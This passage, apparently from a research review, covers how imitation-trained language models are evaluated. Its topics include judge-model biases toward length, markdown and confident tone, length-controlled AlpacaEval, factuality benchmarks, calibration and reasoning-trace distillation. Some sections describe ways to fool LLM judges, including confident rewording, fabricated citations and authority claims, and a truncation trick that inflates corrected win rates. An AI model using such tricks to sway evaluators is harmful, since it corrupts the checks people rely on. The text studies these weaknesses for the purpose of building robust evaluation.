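AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, needed a similar correction. Its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline set that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a developer could exploit it. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Their model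 of the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ is

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x\Big)$$

- $\theta_m-\theta_b$ is the difference in strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$.
- $\phi_{m,b}$ is the effect of length in comparisons between these two models. $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference. The tanh function levels off, so each further addition to an already long answer counts for less.
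- $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects one model more than the other.

The corrected win rate sets the length term to zero and averages over all the instructions. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the three prompts. The correction also reversed some rankings. A fine-tuned Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were nearly twice as long as Claude 3 Opus's, originally had the higher win rate of the two, 34.9% to 29.0%. After the correction, it had the lower one, 30.0% to 40.4%.

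### What the corrections leave out

Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true. Suppose two answers have the same length and layout, but one gives a false date and no rater checks it. The votes split evenly, and since there is no style difference to correct for, the false answer stays tied with the true one.

The features also leave out authoritative tone, so its effect remains. In the invented example, A's remaining lead could come from better facts or from sounding more certain. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added each answer's emoji count and positive or negative sentiment, but these can miss confidence because a confident statement can be emotionally neutral.

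The corrections may also remove credit a model deserves. Working through a problem in writing can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis of existing votes can't separate the two effects. A randomised test that varied only length could separate them.

Correcting for length can even create a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression used for the correction attributed the shortened answers' losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%.

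The researchers' main evidence that the correction works is that AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected scores agree better with human voters, but the researchers note that these voters may also pay more attention to surface features than to facts.

### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Newer judge models are harder to sway, but formatting still affects most of them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup for headers, lists and bold text. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. The bias towards whichever answer came first, common in older judges,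 had almost disappeared.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested confident wording directly. A model took pairs of answers that people had already compared and rewrote the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain, while keeping the content as close as possible. The researchers did the same for added citations, extra length and attractive formatting. The table gives the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

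| Judge | Confident wording | Citations | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 | 28.2 | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 3.1 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 5.6 | 30.5 | 13.7 |

Prometheus 7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, did worst on confident wording, at 68.4%. For the strongest judges, these percentages probably overstate the bias. Across all 12 kinds of change in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by more than 21. The study counts a verdict as right when it matches the answer people preferred, which isn't always the more accurate one.

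The researchers credit reasoning, in which the judge works through the comparison in writing before deciding. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also reports that reasoning makes judges less sensitive to length and order. But Kimi K2, a large model without such a reasoning stage, was about as robust overall as o4-mini, so general ability may explain part of the difference.

Judges that reason before answering can also fail on questions of fact, where accuracy matters most. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attached false claims of authority to wrong answers. The reasoning judges resisted these claims fairly well on questions of preference but were more easily misled on questions of fact. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 first reached the right judgement, then abandoned it because of a made-up citation.

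In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored job-interview answers, and all of them gave higher average scores to confident versions than to hedged ones. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap, 3.74 against 2.44. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges on questions about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong one in 32% of pairs, but only slightly more often than chance when it was the wrong one in half of them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

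Web search lets a judge check claims instead of relying on its own knowledge. Findeis and colleagues built a judge that splits each answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each, and then compares the two answers. On the pairs with planted errors, search raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81% with the original prompt, which simply asked for the better answer. With the longer Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, accuracy was already 78% and search raised it only to 80%. A better prompt alone therefore produced much of the gain, and the judge with search still chose wrongly about one time in five.

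All the judges named here came out in 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 may well do better, but these experiments can't show by how much.

### The value of style

Judges have some reason to reward style. People can use a well-organised answer more quickly, and LMSYS argues that the way an answer is written matters to them as well as its content. Wu and Aji give the example of an accurate explanation of black holes that is too complicated for the eight-year-old who asked. Longer answers can also contain more useful content. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

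This is a good reason to measure clarity, but it doesn't justify everything judge models reward. Soumik had two people compare 30 of his formatted and plain pairs, and on average they preferred markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five judge models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The sample is very small, but it suggests these judges favor formatting more than readers do.

An authoritative tone is harder to defend because, although plain statements save readers time, many readers also take them as a sign that the writer knows the subject. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 40% of answers without a hedge were wrong. A reader who judged the Berkeley student models by their tone would have trusted them more as their measured accuracy fell.

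## Measuring style and accuracy separately

Preference tests mix style with accuracy, so researchers measure the two separately. They compare the student model's writing style with GPT-4's, and use a different test to check the student's claims against known answers.

### How closely the student writes like its teacher

The simplest style measures use a set of prompts that both models have answered. Gudibande and colleagues used the first four measures in this table on models they trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The fifth is another option.

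| Measure | Procedure | Output | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Count the words that the two answers share | Amount of shared wording | Answers on the same subject share words whoever wrote them |
| Length correlation | Compare the two models' answer lengths across all prompts | A number from −1 to 1 | A student that always writes half as much as its teacher still scores 1 |
| Layout | Take the prompts where the teacher used a list and count how often the student did too | A percentage | A student that puts a list in every answer scores 100% |
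| Rated tone | Ask a judge model whether each answer sounds authoritative | A percentage | Once nearly every answer qualifies, it can't show further change |
| Authorship classifier | Train a program on texts from several known models, then run it on the student's answers | Share of answers attributed to the teacher | It may rely on a single stock phrase, and it can name only models it was trained on |

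Software can also compare meanings instead of exact words. BERTScore, a common method, matches numerical representations of the words in two texts. It doesn't separate chatbots well. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models with GPT-4o, and all the BERTScores fell between 0.79 and 0.84.

In their own method, a judge model compares a model's answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt and rates the similarity from 1 to 5, with sub-scores for style, logical structure and content. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63.

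To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the evaluation data, with GPT-4o as the reference, and scored it after each of three passes. Its similarity score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 to 3.98 and then 4.22. After the first pass, its style sub-score was already 1.62 out of 2, while its content sub-score was 1.13, which fits the evidence that student models pick up style first. But they trained and tested the model on the same prompts, so the check doesn't show how the score changes on new ones.

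A high similarity score doesn't prove that one model was trained on another's outputs, because two models that solve the same equation correctly will agree on content and probably on much of the logic. The style sub-score is more useful than the overall rating for studying imitation, since a student model that copies its teacher's style but gets the facts wrong loses points for content.

Lee and colleagues also used prompts designed to make models contradict their official identity. Qwen-Max sometimes called itself Claude. Phi-4, which Microsoft designed to learn from GPT models, mostly named Microsoft as its developer, alone or together with OpenAI. The researchers think Microsoft had curated the training data about the model's identity. Developers can evidently remove such clues, so this test can miss a model even when its teacher is known.

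### Choices that the task leaves open

Similarity between models is better evidence of imitation when they could have done the task differently. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, studied models that handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. To cancel a flight, every model has to call the cancellation tool. Looking up the reservation first is optional, so if two models do it, they may have learned the habit from the same source.

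The researchers treat a tool as mandatory for task $t$ if every model that completed the task used it:

$$F_t=\bigcap_{M\in\mathcal{M}^*_t}\text{Tools}(M,t)$$

$\mathcal{M}^*_t$ is the set of successful models, and $\text{Tools}(M,t)$ is the set of tools that model $M$ called. Action graph similarity is the average of three scores. The first is how often two models agree on whether to use each tool that isn't mandatory. Counting the mandatory tools would have raised agreement between other companies' models and the reference model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, by an average of 12.2 percentage points. The other two scores compare the order in which models do things, such as checking a record after changing it, and how they reuse tool results.

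For a test on a student model with a known teacher, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on 200 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's task records. DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the training, served as a control.

| Similarity of the student (teacher: Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Action graph similarity to Claude | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Action graph similarity to DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
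| Standard graph comparison with Claude | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Standard graph comparison with DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

The standard comparison showed about the same increase for DeepSeek-R1 as for Claude, so only the new score could have identified the teacher, and only in one experiment with one student.

Among models from other companies, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 was closest to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring 82.7% against 83.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. Yang and colleagues read this as inherited behaviour and report that the pattern held whether the models succeeded or failed. Their figures for optional tools only partly support this. When both models completed the task, Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude far more often than GPT-5 did (0.66 against 0.20). When both failed, Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (0.39) than with Claude (0.36). All the tasks were English-language customer service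 for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. Similar habits could also come from shared training data.

### Short factual questions

None of these scores measures whether an answer is true. Truth is easiest to grade on short questions with one indisputable answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions of this kind, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A second person answered every question independently, and the researchers kept only the questions where the two answers matched. They estimate that about 3% of the remaining questions are faulty.

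A ChatGPT-based grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Unlike the exact matching in the Berkeley test, it accepts a right answer inside a longer sentence, so a student model isn't penalized for a conversational style.

The main result is an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. This simplifies to

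$$F=\frac{2c}{N+A}$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $N$ the number of questions and $A$ the number attempted.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |

The F-score still encourages guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice its chance of being right to the numerator. It therefore raises the score whenever that chance is more than half the current F-score, or 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an alternative that deducts a fixed number of points for each wrong answer. With a deduction of one point, as in the last column, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first.

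SimpleQA is also hard for small models. The question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got wrong. GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% correctly. A small student model might score so low before training on GPT-4's outputs that the test could barely detect a further drop in accuracy.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduces SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. It removes near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded), corrects or drops disputed answers, and gives numerical answers an acceptable range. Its grading instructions also count a response as not attempted if it lists several possible answers without choosing one.

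In Haas and colleagues' September 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3. Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3. It attempted only 35.5% of the questions but was right on 54.1% of those, about the same as GPT-5. In selecting questions, Haas and colleagues favoured those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed, which may put those and closely related models at a disadvantage. Models with web search got nearly everything right, so the test measures recall only when search is off.

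*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test that uses questions that interest many users and keeps only those whose answers Wikipedia supports. This restriction suits research on imitation because a base model has probably seen the relevant page in pretraining.

### Tests with a penalty for wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, made the deduction part of the main score. Their software wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and another model grades the response. The score is

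$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

where $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unanswered questions. They also report a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right.

When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 tied for first in accuracy, with 39% correct. But its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly and its index was around −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of 36, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge is a flaw.

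Scores have risen a lot since then. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 43. In October it released a new version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

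The hallucination rate means little without the accuracy figure. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in August, 1%, but a model with about a billion parameters can't answer most of the questions, and it presumably declined nearly all of those. The instruction to abstain also matters because people rarely include one in an ordinary chat, so a student model might pass this test and still give confident wrong answers in normal use. Running the questions with and without the instruction would show the difference.

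Artificial Analysis now measures style in a separate test, AA-PersonalityBench, which rates 30 personality traits and ignores correctness.

### Checking longer answers claim by claim

A chatbot's answer often contains dozens of claims, some true and some false. *FActScore* (2023) describes a way to score such answers. A model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and then checks each statement against a source such as Wikipedia. The score for an answer $y$ is

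$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by the source}]$$

where $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the set of atomic facts in the answer. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it responds to.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the assumptions behind scoring a text by the share of its claims that a source supports. There must be no dispute about whether the source supports a claim, every claim must matter equally, and the source must not contradict or repeat itself. Equal weighting is often unrealistic because it counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong middle name. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the source doesn't mention it.

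The score also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. An answer with one true sentence scores 100%, while a full biography with 18 true claims and 2 false ones scores 90%. A student can therefore improve its score by writing less.

Refusals can distort the results even more, as *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 3 4B on crowd-sourced answers and another on the same answers after GPT-5 mini had removed claims that the base model couldn't recall. Each copy then wrote biographies of 500 people. The copy trained on the original answers had a FActScore of 34.1, and the copy trained on the filtered answers had 76.4.

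However, they counted a refusal as fully supported, and the second student refused 252 times. Its average for the 248 biographies it wrote works out to about 52. Even that average overstates its accuracy relative to the first student's, because it mostly refused to write about people on whom the first student had hallucinated. It also produced about half as many supported claims, 2,561 against 5,061. Becker and colleagues say the higher score reflects a more cautious policy, not better writing at the same coverage.

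### Calibration error

To measure calibration, a researcher needs a confidence level for each answer. The answers are sorted into groups by confidence, and the researcher compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

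Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a student answers 100 questions with these results, which are invented:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 5 points |

The calibration error is $0.6\times30+0.4\times5=20$ points. A low error isn't enough to make a model useful. This student got 54 answers right, so if it had stated 54% confidence every time, its error would have been zero, but a user could not have told its right answers from its wrong ones. The error also depends on how the researcher groups the answers.

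Wei and colleagues measured models' confidence in two ways. They asked models to state a percentage with each answer, and these percentages were consistently higher than the models' accuracy. They also asked each question 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer. For OpenAI's o1-preview, that frequency roughly matched its accuracy. Frequency is probably the safer choice for an imitation model, because the model may have learned to copy stated percentages such as "95%" from its teacher.

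### The share of the gap closed

Style and accuracy scores come in different units. To compare them, a researcher can calculate how much of the original gap between base model and teacher the student has closed:

$$G=\frac{\text{student}-\text{base}}{\text{teacher}-\text{base}}$$

A student that hasn't changed scores 0%, one that matches its teacher scores 100%, and one that has moved further from its teacher has a negative score. In the Berkeley experiment, the score for list use was $(81-13)/(83-13)$, or about 97%.

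| Measure (teacher: ChatGPT) | Base | Student | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Natural Questions, 13B, broad data | 20% | 15% | 31% | −45% |
| Natural Questions, 13B, targeted data | 20% | 27% | 31% | 64% |

For the style measures, the teacher's figure comes from ChatGPT's second answer to each prompt. Broad imitation closed most of the style gap, but factual recall got worse, at least as measured by exact matching.

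The calculation is unreliable when the teacher is barely better than the base model. If the teacher scored 31% and the base model 29%, one extra point for the student would change the result by 50 percentage points. The result also depends on how the researcher prompts the base model. Without examples, a base model may ramble and score badly, which makes the student's improvement look larger than it is. Gudibande and colleagues write in their main text that the Natural Questions prompts contained three examples, but in a table caption they call the test zero-shot, meaning it had none.

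### Controls for a fair test

The models being compared need to share a base model, because ranking chatbots built on different ones mixes the effect of imitation with what each learned in pretraining. Becker and colleagues kept the base model and training settings fixed, so they could attribute differences between their student models to the training answers. Training another copy of the base model on human-written answers to the same prompts would isolate the effect of the teacher model, but the Berkeley experiment did not include one.

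The test should also include tasks that the imitation data doesn't cover. For their human ratings, Gudibande and colleagues removed prompts worded too much like a training example, although such a filter can miss paraphrases. The −45% on broad data is a better guide to factual recall than the 64% on targeted data, because the targeted data resembled the test. Keeping questions private also helps. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of its questions, and across 86 models the average scores on public and private ones differed by just 0.2 points, so there is little sign that training on the public set has inflated the results.

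Abstentions need to be counted separately for both the base model and the student. Suppose a base model gets 20 questions right, gets 30 wrong, and declines to answer 50. After imitation training, it gets 20 right, gets 75 wrong, and declines 5. Its accuracy hasn't changed, so the share of the gap closed is zero, but it now gives two and a half times as many wrong answers.

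## What explanations and reasoning traces transfer

The Berkeley student models were trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, in which most answers give a result without much working. The main objection to the Berkeley conclusion is that a student model trained on answers that show the working also learns a method, which it can apply to questions that weren't in its training data.

If the teacher answers 17 × 24 with only "408", the student gets one product to learn from. If the teacher writes "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408", the example also shows how to split a hard multiplication into easy ones. This method recurs across many training answers, as closing summaries do, unlike a single fact such as a poet's birthplace. The repetition that teaches tone quickly should therefore help with methods too. Writing out the working also helps when the student answers a new question,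 because each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, and it doesn't have to produce the answer in one step.

A model's reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. In 2023 a trace was usually a paragraph or two, but since late 2024 some models have written traces of many thousands of tokens.

### Orca

Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) wrote *Orca* in reply to the Berkeley paper, which had argued that matching ChatGPT by imitation would take an enormous and much more varied dataset. The Microsoft researchers tried to build one from about five million prompts in FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. To each prompt they added one of 16 instructions, such as to think step by step and justify the answer. ChatGPT answered all five million prompts, and GPT-4 answered one million of them. The researchers then fine-tuned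 LLaMA 13B, first on ChatGPT's answers and then on GPT-4's.

| Model | Teacher | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | ChatGPT | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Orca 13B | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| ChatGPT | – | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4 | – | 67.4 | 62.0 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult puzzles on topics such as logic and dates, and AGIEval takes its questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT. Both are scored against known answers, so a judge's preference for confident prose can't explain Orca's lead over Vicuna. The two models also share a base model.

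It's harder to say how much of the lead came from the explanations, because Orca also trained on about 70 times as many examples as Vicuna, and FLAN's prompts look more like exam questions than ShareGPT's do. Orca's AGIEval score was about 4.5 points lower without the ChatGPT stage, so the amount of data (or the order of the teacher models) evidently mattered. Orca still contradicts the strongest reading of the Berkeley paper, that a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs gains only style.

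### The DeepSeek-R1 students

Better evidence came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had trained its model R1 largely by reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, using a program to check the answers. R1 learned to write long traces in which it tries an approach, reconsiders it, checks the result and sometimes starts again.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then used R1 as a teacher. The company collected about 800,000 examples, of which around 600,000 contained reasoning traces. It kept a trace only if the final answer was correct. The other 200,000 or so examples covered writing, factual questions and similar tasks. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models on this text, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. R1's parameters are public, so its students aren't imitation models in the strict sense, but they learned only from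 its text.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, taught by R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B, taught by R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 32B, taught by R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B, taught by R1 | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
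| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

AIME is an American school mathematics contest, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. On AIME, a seven-billion-parameter student model solved about six times as many problems as GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, which also requires specialist knowledge, it only matched GPT-4o. This difference is what one would expect if reasoning traces transfer problem-solving methods more readily than facts.

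DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning directly on a 32B Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps. It did much worse than a model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's outputs. For a small model, imitating a stronger model's reasoning took less compute and worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

### A student of 920 solutions

The R1 students were trained on 800,000 examples, but they may not have needed that many. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 920 examples, making five passes over the data. The examples were all the AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, each with one solution from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers kept wrong solutions, so about 134 of the traces end in an incorrect answer. They compared the fine-tuned model with three published models that other groups had trained from the same base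 by reinforcement learning on between 8,000 and 57,000 problems.

| Test | Base model | Best of three reinforcement-learning models | Student of DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9% | 57.7% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 | 70.1% | 90.7% | 93.8% |

HMMT is another school contest, and MATH500 is a set of easier problems. The researchers note that the numbers of examples aren't directly comparable, because each of the 920 includes a full solution by a much stronger model. Even so, if the traces averaged 14,000 tokens, roughly what the student writes on AIME problems, the dataset would contain only about 13 million tokens, less than a tenth of the Berkeley group's largest training set.

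The student's gain comes partly from reliably solving problems that the base model could already solve some of the time, but this doesn't explain all of it. On AIME 2024, the base model scored 16.8% with a single attempt at each problem, and given eight attempts it found the correct answer at least once for 46.9% of the problems. The student got 61.2% with one attempt. On AIME 2025, it got 50.0% with one attempt, while the base model managed 27.9% with eight. The comparison is reasonably fair in the amount of text generated, since eight of the base model's short answers total about 9,000 tokens and one of the student's about 14,000. If anything, it favours the base model, which in normal use would also have to pick out the right attempt.

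The score on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, rose by 25 points even though all 920 training examples were mathematics. The traces can't have taught the student much biology or chemistry, so the gain must have come from better use of what Qwen had learned in pretraining, with some help from answering in a consistent format.

### Structure and wording

R1's students also picked up its style. Hu, Lu and colleagues counted words in the answers to the AIME 2024 problems and found "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" throughout both the student's answers and R1's. The base model and the reinforcement-learning models hardly used them. This leaves open whether the student's ability came from the style or was transferred alongside it.

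To test how much the style matters, researchers blocked the student model from writing its most distinctive words. Its scores dropped but remained comparable, and it often still changed course and expressed doubt about its results with different wording. The distinctive words seem to help a little, but the student had also learned something besides them.

Another way is to damage the training traces and see which kinds of damage matter. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as teachers. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 undamaged traces, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Then they corrupted the traces' content and structure separately.

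Changing the content of the traces did little harm, whether they ended in wrong answers, had digits replaced at random or had words such as "wait" removed. A student trained only on traces with wrong final answers was 3.2 points less accurate on average than one trained on correct traces. Accuracy fell much more when whole steps were deleted, inserted or shuffled, so that a step no longer followed from the one before, even though the sentences themselves were unchanged. Shuffling two thirds of the steps lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 13 points. That contest has only 30 problems, so 13 points is about four problems and 3 points is about one, but breaking up the steps also lowered accuracy on other tests.

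Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters and its content doesn't. This seems right about what a student model must be shown. A model that learned arithmetic in pretraining doesn't need traces with correct sums to learn to check its sums. The conclusion would be much less plausible for a student that lacked the underlying skill, and it doesn't apply to facts, because changing one digit in a date makes the date wrong.

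In *Style over Substance: Distilled Language Models Reason via Stylistic Replication*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified structural and verbal patterns in successful reasoning traces and built a synthetic dataset to reproduce them. Student models trained on this dataset did about as well as those trained on traces from a real reasoning model, and they improved over their starting point even when the synthetic traces led to wrong answers. Lippmann and Yang conclude that the reasoning ability of distilled models relies heavily on surface patterns.

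Some of these patterns may be more than surface style. In a trace where "let me check this another way" is followed by a check, the student model sees a second calculation as well as a phrase. A student that copies the phrase will often do the check too, because a check always follows it in the training text. This is something the student can do in a maths problem, whereas opening a chat answer with "She was born in" commits it to naming a city it may not know.

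### When the teacher's style changes

If students depend on how a trace is written, changing the teacher's writing style should weaken them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) tested this as a defence against copying. The study steered the teacher, Google's Gemma 3 12B, into four unusual styles by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations as it wrote. The styles were thinking aloud informally, using dense jargon, wandering off to an irrelevant problem and coming back, and following a wrong approach before correcting it. The teacher's accuracy hardly changed.

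Four small student models trained on a mixture of these styles scored roughly 6% to 12% lower on two maths tests than students trained on the normal teacher's outputs. Training on a single style could lower scores further. Digressions cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on grade-school maths by up to 32%, even though the teacher itself did best in that style.

The result supports Lippmann and Yang less directly than it seems to, because only the jargon and the informal style are matters of wording. Putting an irrelevant problem in the middle of a solution changes the order and content of the steps, which is closer to what Li, Cao and colleagues did when they inserted steps at random. A repair experiment also suggests that more than wording was involved. The students stayed as weak as before when software reworded the traces without understanding them, but they recovered when a stronger language model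 removed the irrelevant parts and put the rest in plain prose, keeping every calculation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay acknowledge that this kind of repair makes the defence weak against a determined copier. The defence also did little on multiple-choice questions, and had a marked effect only when at least three quarters of the training answers were altered.

### Effort in the wrong places

Accuracy isn't the only thing a student could learn from a trace. A good reasoner also spends more effort on harder problems, and here the R1 students did badly. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took over the same problems. (The first Chinese phrase refers to a man who copied the walk of another city's people and forgot his own.) The problems included arithmetic, syllogisms, questions about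 relations and everyday judgements about causes. The measure is a correlation,

$$r=\operatorname{Corr}(\log C,\;\log RT)$$

where $C$ is the number of tokens the model spends on a problem and $RT$ is the human response time.

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Six Qwen and Llama models without R1's traces | 0.53 | 85.7% |
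| The six students of R1 | 0.34 | 90.0% |

The students were more accurate than the comparison models, but where they put their effort matched people and R1 less closely. The researchers describe the students as copying the length of R1's reasoning without its purpose. They attribute this to the imitation loss, which weights a filler word as heavily as the step that solves the problem, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a long trace only if it leads to a correct answer.

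They also propose a law that students lengthen their old answers by a constant factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. This can't fully explain the fall in $r$ from 0.53 to 0.34, because multiplying every $C$ by 2.44 adds the same constant to every $\log C$, which doesn't change the correlation. The students must also have lengthened some answers much more than others, for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

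The baseline is also weak, because the comparison models were instruction-trained versions of Qwen and Llama, while DeepSeek started most of its students from versions without that training. The students' lower correlation may therefore not be a result of their training. The transfer was not a failure, since accuracy rose. Writing more helps most on problems that can be worked out, such as syllogisms, where accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. On the everyday judgements, it rose by only about 2 points, to 67.1%, and three of the six students did slightly worse than their counterparts. The gains on arithmetic and logic were smaller still, but the comparison models already got more than 90% of those problems right.

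### Longer reasoning about facts

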